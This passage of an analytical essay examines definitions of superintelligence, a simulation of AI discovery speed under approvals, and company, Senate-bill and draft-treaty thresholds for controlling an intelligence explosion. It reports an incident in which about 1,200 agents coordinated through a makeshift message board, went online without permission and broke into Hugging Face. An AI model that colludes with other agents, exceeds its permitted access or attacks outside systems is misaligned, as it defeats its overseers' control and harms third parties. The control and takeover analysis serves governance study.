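Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes an agent's competence as IKC + KC + C. Without control, competence is zero. An agent with full knowledge and control but no intelligence scores 2, and full intelligence raises this only to 3. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. Control matters so much in it partly by definition, because Luuk counts any new permissions a machine obtains through its intelligence as control.

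He then simulates agents that look for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. An agent with intelligence β (beta) picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is:

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gives a regular agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, the agents' chances are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligence is about 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, the chances are 10.9% and 90.1%, and the superintelligence is about 8.3 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine, but never exceeds it.

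The table gives each agent's average time, over 100 runs, to make all the discoveries open to it. Testing a hypothesis takes 100 units of time in the physical scenarios and 1 unit in the others. In the scenarios with approvals, ten hypotheses that many others depend on need authorisation, which makes each take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case.

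| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the knowledge at the start, no added false leads | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three false leads per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% of the knowledge, nine false leads per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% of the knowledge, nine false leads per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
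| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that people who expect a fast takeoff face a dilemma, because superintelligence brings a large advantage only where there are many false leads, and in the physical world each test takes time that intelligence can't remove. He therefore recommends prioritizing restrictions on what AI systems can do and find out over limits on their intelligence. He accepts that purely digital tasks are an exception, because tests there can be very fast.

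Much of this result depends on the model's assumptions. The ceiling of nine comes from setting the two agents' β values at 0.1 and 0.9. If the weaker agent's β is 0.009 instead, the ceiling rises to 100, and the largest speed-up in the simulations was 55. The agents also can't invent faster tests or learn from one result which other hypotheses are promising. Luuk calls the fixed testing time the model's strongest structural commitment and acknowledges that better instruments could make later experiments much faster.

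A deeper problem is that more intelligence only helps an agent reach the same knowledge sooner. Even an agent that chooses almost entirely at random ends up knowing about as much as the superintelligence, although it takes about 82 times as long in the physical scenario without approvals. If a mouse were such an agent, it would eventually work out everything that a physicist could. The model therefore can't represent AI++ or Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which are supposed to do things that people can't manage in practice. It comes closer to a speed superintelligence, except that its experiments don't get any faster.

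In the digital case, approvals slow the superintelligence disproportionately, as Luuk says, but they add less time for it than for the regular agent. The superintelligence takes 4.9 times as long with approvals, an increase of 41 units of time, while the regular agent takes 1.6 times as long, an increase of about 56 units. Even with approvals, the superintelligence finishes well before the regular agent does without them.

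More importantly, no agent in the model ever bypasses an approval. People who expect to lose control of superintelligence doubt that approvals would be this secure. Luuk considers the objection that every complex system has a flaw through which a superintelligence could gain critical authority. If that is true, he says, control is ultimately futile and only alignment can protect us. He replies that superintelligence doesn't imply such a flaw, because whether one exists depends on how people have built the particular system. This is a good reply, but it also means the simulation can't show that approvals would work.

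### What a definition can settle

Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be, but they disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. Agreeing on a definition of superintelligence, and even on a forecast of its effects, evidently does not settle that question.

Two of the claims about control do follow from definitions. Under Good's definition, and very nearly under Bostrom's, no single person working unaided could match the machine at supervising machines. And if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals, a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals. These claims rule out two easy reasons for confidence, that people will be clever enough to supervise the machine and that its intelligence will ensure it has good goals, but they don't imply that control is impossible.

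Of these definitions, only speed superintelligence implies that a system thinks faster than humans. An AI++ might think no faster than we do. A speed superintelligence running at ten thousand times human speed would have about a week to think for every minute a human supervisor took to respond. That extra time matters much less if the system has to wait for permission before it can act.

Other common claims need facts that no definition of intelligence supplies:

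| Claim | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|
| Isolation would fail | What the system can reach, which particular skills it has, and whether it wants to leave |
| Its goals would probably be harmful | Which goals the training produces, and whether successors keep them |
| Nobody could verify that it was safe | How developers built it, and whether anyone can define harm precisely enough |
| It would gain power within days | How long the necessary experiments take, and what it can do without approval |
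| People could not take control back | How its power compares with that of institutions and other AI systems |

Most of these facts matter for less intelligent systems too. Sauchelli notes that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent. A system of roughly human intelligence that ran a country's power grid might be harder to bring back under control than a far more intelligent one that could only comment on proofs.

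## Definitions in company rules, bills and treaties

Anyone enforcing a rule about superintelligence needs a test they can apply to a particular system, preferably before it is built. Chalmers's AI++, a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, doesn't provide one. Nobody can measure that distance, and once a machine was plainly that far above us, it would be too late to prevent it. Some rule-writers try to make the comparison with humans precise. Others measure something else, such as the computing power used to train a system or how much the system speeds up AI research.

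### Scales for comparing AI with people

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (superhuman). A level 1 system does about as well as an unskilled person. A system reaches levels 2, 3 and 4 by doing at least as well as 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and level 5 by outperforming everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be at level 5 in its own field. A general system at level 5 counts as "artificial superintelligence". Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as a level 1 general system.

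Percentiles are clearer than Chalmers's "average human" because they compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. But a system slightly better than every human and one vastly better are both at level 5, so the scale doesn't distinguish AI+ from AI++. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks a general system has to do.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the kind of hierarchy that psychologists put beneath g, the general factor of intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

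People can actually run this test, though someone else could choose unequal weights. The score can't go above 100%, so it doesn't measure superintelligence either. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10% for mathematics as one that did well on the test's ordinary problems.

### A call for prohibition, and what companies mean by the word

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the full wording. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed the statement. The institute has since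 counted about 134,000 signatures, but the statement is not legally binding.

The sentence people signed doesn't define superintelligence, but a preamble describes the companies' goal as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defined it as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", which sounds like a higher threshold. This vagueness is useful in an appeal, since people who disagree about the details can all sign, but in a law it would let any developer argue that its next system didn't quite qualify.

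Companies have used the word "superintelligence" more and more loosely. Amadori and colleagues list several that had made superintelligence an explicit aim by September 2025. One is Safe Superintelligence, whose founders say it has one goal and one product. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which suggests he already thought the word had other senses.

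In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, by which he meant something closer to a very capable assistant than to a machine that far surpasses humans. Microsoft described a system for diagnosing difficult cases as a step towards "medical superintelligence". In November it announced that it was pursuing "humanist superintelligence", which could include systems for a single field. Bostrom's definitions exclude a system that is good only at medicine, just as they exclude a chess program, because its ability is limited to one field. If a court interpreted a ban on superintelligence according to the industry's usage, it might apply the ban to a diagnostic tool.

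### A Senate bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. Under the bill, "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has all of three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
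- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition sets a surprisingly low bar. Matching people in most domains is roughly Chalmers's human-level AI, although the bill doesn't specify whether the human is average or exceptional. The third condition makes danger part of the definition, so a system far more intelligent than anyone wouldn't count if people could reliably control it. But the words "potentially" and "plausibly" broaden the definition, because it is hard to rule out that a capable programming system could improve itself.

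Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or the system's numerical settings on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least a million dollars a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only the programme's advice, not these duties. Officials would help Congress judge whether systems might reach superintelligence, and would propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

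This division of labour seems sensible, because a developer knows how many operations a training run will use before starting it. The definition the testers would use most, "loss-of-control scenario", is weaker because it includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. An ordinary software bug might qualify.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a review on the governance site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found only small problems with the bill and called it an exciting step. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no action beyond the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

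### A draft treaty

MIRI's own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), goes much further. It is a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the treaty itself defines it as any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

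The treaty definition is based directly on what the drafters fear, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But whether a system meets it depends on the system's access and our defences as well as its intelligence, so one that was brilliant at designing viruses and mediocre at everything else might qualify. Nobody could safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets the definition.

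Scher and colleagues get round this with a presumption. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only that the developer broke the limits, which are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model.
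- Any run of more than 10^22 operations needs approval and monitoring.

The top limit is a hundredth of the figure that triggers the Senate bill. It is also below what some developers had already used by 2025. For example, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

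To enforce the limits, the parties would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a secret run of that size would be impractical. But they would need only about two weeks to reach 10^22, so a small group could use an unmonitored cluster for a run that legally required approval.

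Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given level kept halving every 8.4 months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, then after four years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what takes about 5 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms and let the parties revise the thresholds. Restricting research is much harder to verify than counting chips, because a few people can do some of it with a whiteboard. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to verify compliance.

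An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also aimed to restrict "godlike" AI by limiting computing power. No government has adopted either text. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* still presents its agreement as an example of what countries might sign, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

### Company thresholds for automated AI research

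The leading AI companies have written thresholds based on how much of a company's research AI can do, or how much faster progress has become. These thresholds don't mention superintelligence.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. A model meets this test if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if the company achieves a new generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

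A High rating triggers tighter security. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time, OpenAI hadn't yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities, and the 2025 text called for halting development until it had. OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, after putting safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2026).

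According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the models that the company released in July reached even High in self-improvement. By then OpenAI was using AI in nearly every part of its work, so the rating depends heavily on what one expects from a mid-career engineer. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on how it complies with California's and the European Union's rules.

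Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, also offers two ways to cross its threshold:

1. Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

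Anthropic's policy requires the rate of AI progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough if they duplicate each other's work. In Jones's growth model, with the duplication parameter λ at 0.6, doubling the rate takes more than three times the labour. An earlier version of the policy could be read as referring to either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the wording in April after readers pointed this out.

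Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models systematically for bad tendencies, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. For instance, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive couldn't misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. The original policy did commit the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

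The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for accelerating AI progress and automating AI development. A model reaches the first level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no number for "substantially". It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At either level, the framework calls for stronger security and a review of the safety case, including for large-scale use inside the company.

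### When the alarms would go off

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's speed test comes too late, that the company assesses itself, and that terms like "generational improvement" and "several months" have no precise meaning. Seven months at five times the old pace would bring almost three years' worth of progress before anyone declared that the threshold had been crossed.

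The timetable that Chan and colleagues derive from estimates of the returns to research makes the first criticism look stronger still. In their model, AI does all the research from the start and progress keeps accelerating. The pace doubles after about nine and a half months and reaches five times its original level after about 15 months. If OpenAI then waited three more months to confirm the speed-up, progress would already be more than 20 times its original pace. The modelled pace becomes infinite less than a month later, so the exact figures are unreliable, and bottlenecks could slow everything down. But if growth is faster than exponential, far more progress happens during several months of waiting for confirmation than it would under steady growth. Anthropic's test should give an earlier warning, because it uses a smaller multiple and counts a doubling that is only expected. OpenAI's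 other test, the superhuman research scientist, might also trigger sooner.

The essay proposes halting development when METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Astra's horizon is about 12 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will reach two working months in mid-2028. An outsider could apply this test before any explosion began, but a model might pass two months and still be poor at choosing what to research.

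Anthropic seems to have had the same problem as OpenAI. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

| Test | What it measures | Who decides | Can anyone apply it before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Share of skilled adults outperformed | Whoever runs the tests | No |
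| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Whoever runs the tests | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superiority to humans, by an unspecified margin | No body named | No |
| Senate bill: superintelligence | Autonomy, breadth and dangerous self-modification | Energy Department advises Congress | Only as a forecast |
| Senate bill: developers' duties | More than 10^26 operations in training | Energy Department | Yes |
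| Draft treaty: superintelligence | Ability to destroy humanity | The parties, mostly by presumption | No |
| Draft treaty: training limits | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The treaty's technical body | Yes |
| OpenAI | Help to researchers; fivefold pace | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic | Replacement of research staff; doubled pace | Anthropic, with some outside review | Partly, since an expected doubling counts |
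| Google DeepMind | Replacement of a research team; "substantial" acceleration | Google DeepMind | No |

Only the counts of operations can be used to determine in advance whether a system meets a definition, but they are the least informative about intelligence. The company thresholds are much closer to the feedback loop that Good described, but the organisation with the most to lose from a positive result usually decides whether a threshold has been met.

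### A superhuman programmer that can't run a project

Suppose a developer builds a system that is better than every human at mathematics and programming but loses track of any project lasting more than a few days. Today's best models are fairly close to this description.

The system would not count as superintelligent under any of the definitions that compare AI with humans. On Google DeepMind's scale, it is superhuman in two narrow fields but ranks lower as a general system. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, it would get full marks for mathematics but probably lose marks for long-term memory. The Senate bill requires AI to work effectively over long stretches, which the system can't do. However, the bill also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to do so. If a simple program that kept notes and reminded the system of its plans would fix the weakness, the system might meet this condition,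 but it would still need to match humans in most domains.

The rules based on the number of training operations apply regardless. If training took 3 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have to join the testing programme under the Senate bill and would have used 300 times the operations the draft treaty allows. If a more efficient algorithm produced the same system with 5 × 10^21 operations, neither the bill's limits nor the treaty's would apply.

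Under OpenAI's rules, the system would very likely reach High in self-improvement, since it would be a better programmer than any mid-career engineer, but it wouldn't count as a superhuman research scientist. It might also reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions for that rating, either of which is enough. One is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A superhuman programmer might well do this one flaw at a time, even if it couldn't run a long campaign.

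It also fails Anthropic's first test, because somebody still has to manage the research. Whether it passes the second depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's efforts. Suppose mathematics and programming take up 60% of researchers' time, and the system does all of it almost instantly. The same people could then do 2.5 times as much work. With no duplication, progress would also be 2.5 times as fast, which would cross the threshold. With λ at 0.6, to account for duplication, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, which would fall short. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether an increase of that size was substantial.

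So the system could help start an intelligence explosion, and could be extremely dangerous in the hands of a hacker, without counting as superintelligent under any of these texts. A ban that relied only on the word "superintelligent" would not cover it.

### Proposals for governing an explosion

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and say that a precise definition is left to future work. Their proposals start with gathering the information that such a definition would need.

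Companies would report standard figures to governments and auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help to settle the dispute about whether computing power is a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research done inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or placing outside examiners inside companies, as bank and nuclear regulators do. Companies would then no longer be the only ones assessing their own work.

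The next group of proposals would slow or constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could allow further development only if monitoring is adequate, prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and develop ways to verify international agreements. They could also require companies to run some automated research on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues support this with an incident from 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

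Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might limit how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, which would bring back the problem of scales. If regulators capped the annual increase at ten points on a logarithmic index, like chess ratings, the underlying quantity could still grow exponentially. Regulators would also need to decide which capabilities to include, or a company could stay under the cap while its systems became superhuman at AI research. Chan and colleagues also raise the risk that a government could use badly designed powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

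Their remaining proposals concern preparation, and most need no threshold. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, pay for better medical defences against biological attacks, and run war games that simulate an explosion. They could also give citizens and civil society AI tools for detecting unlawful uses of AI. Chan and colleagues want much of this work to begin now, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build and an explosion might leave only months to act.
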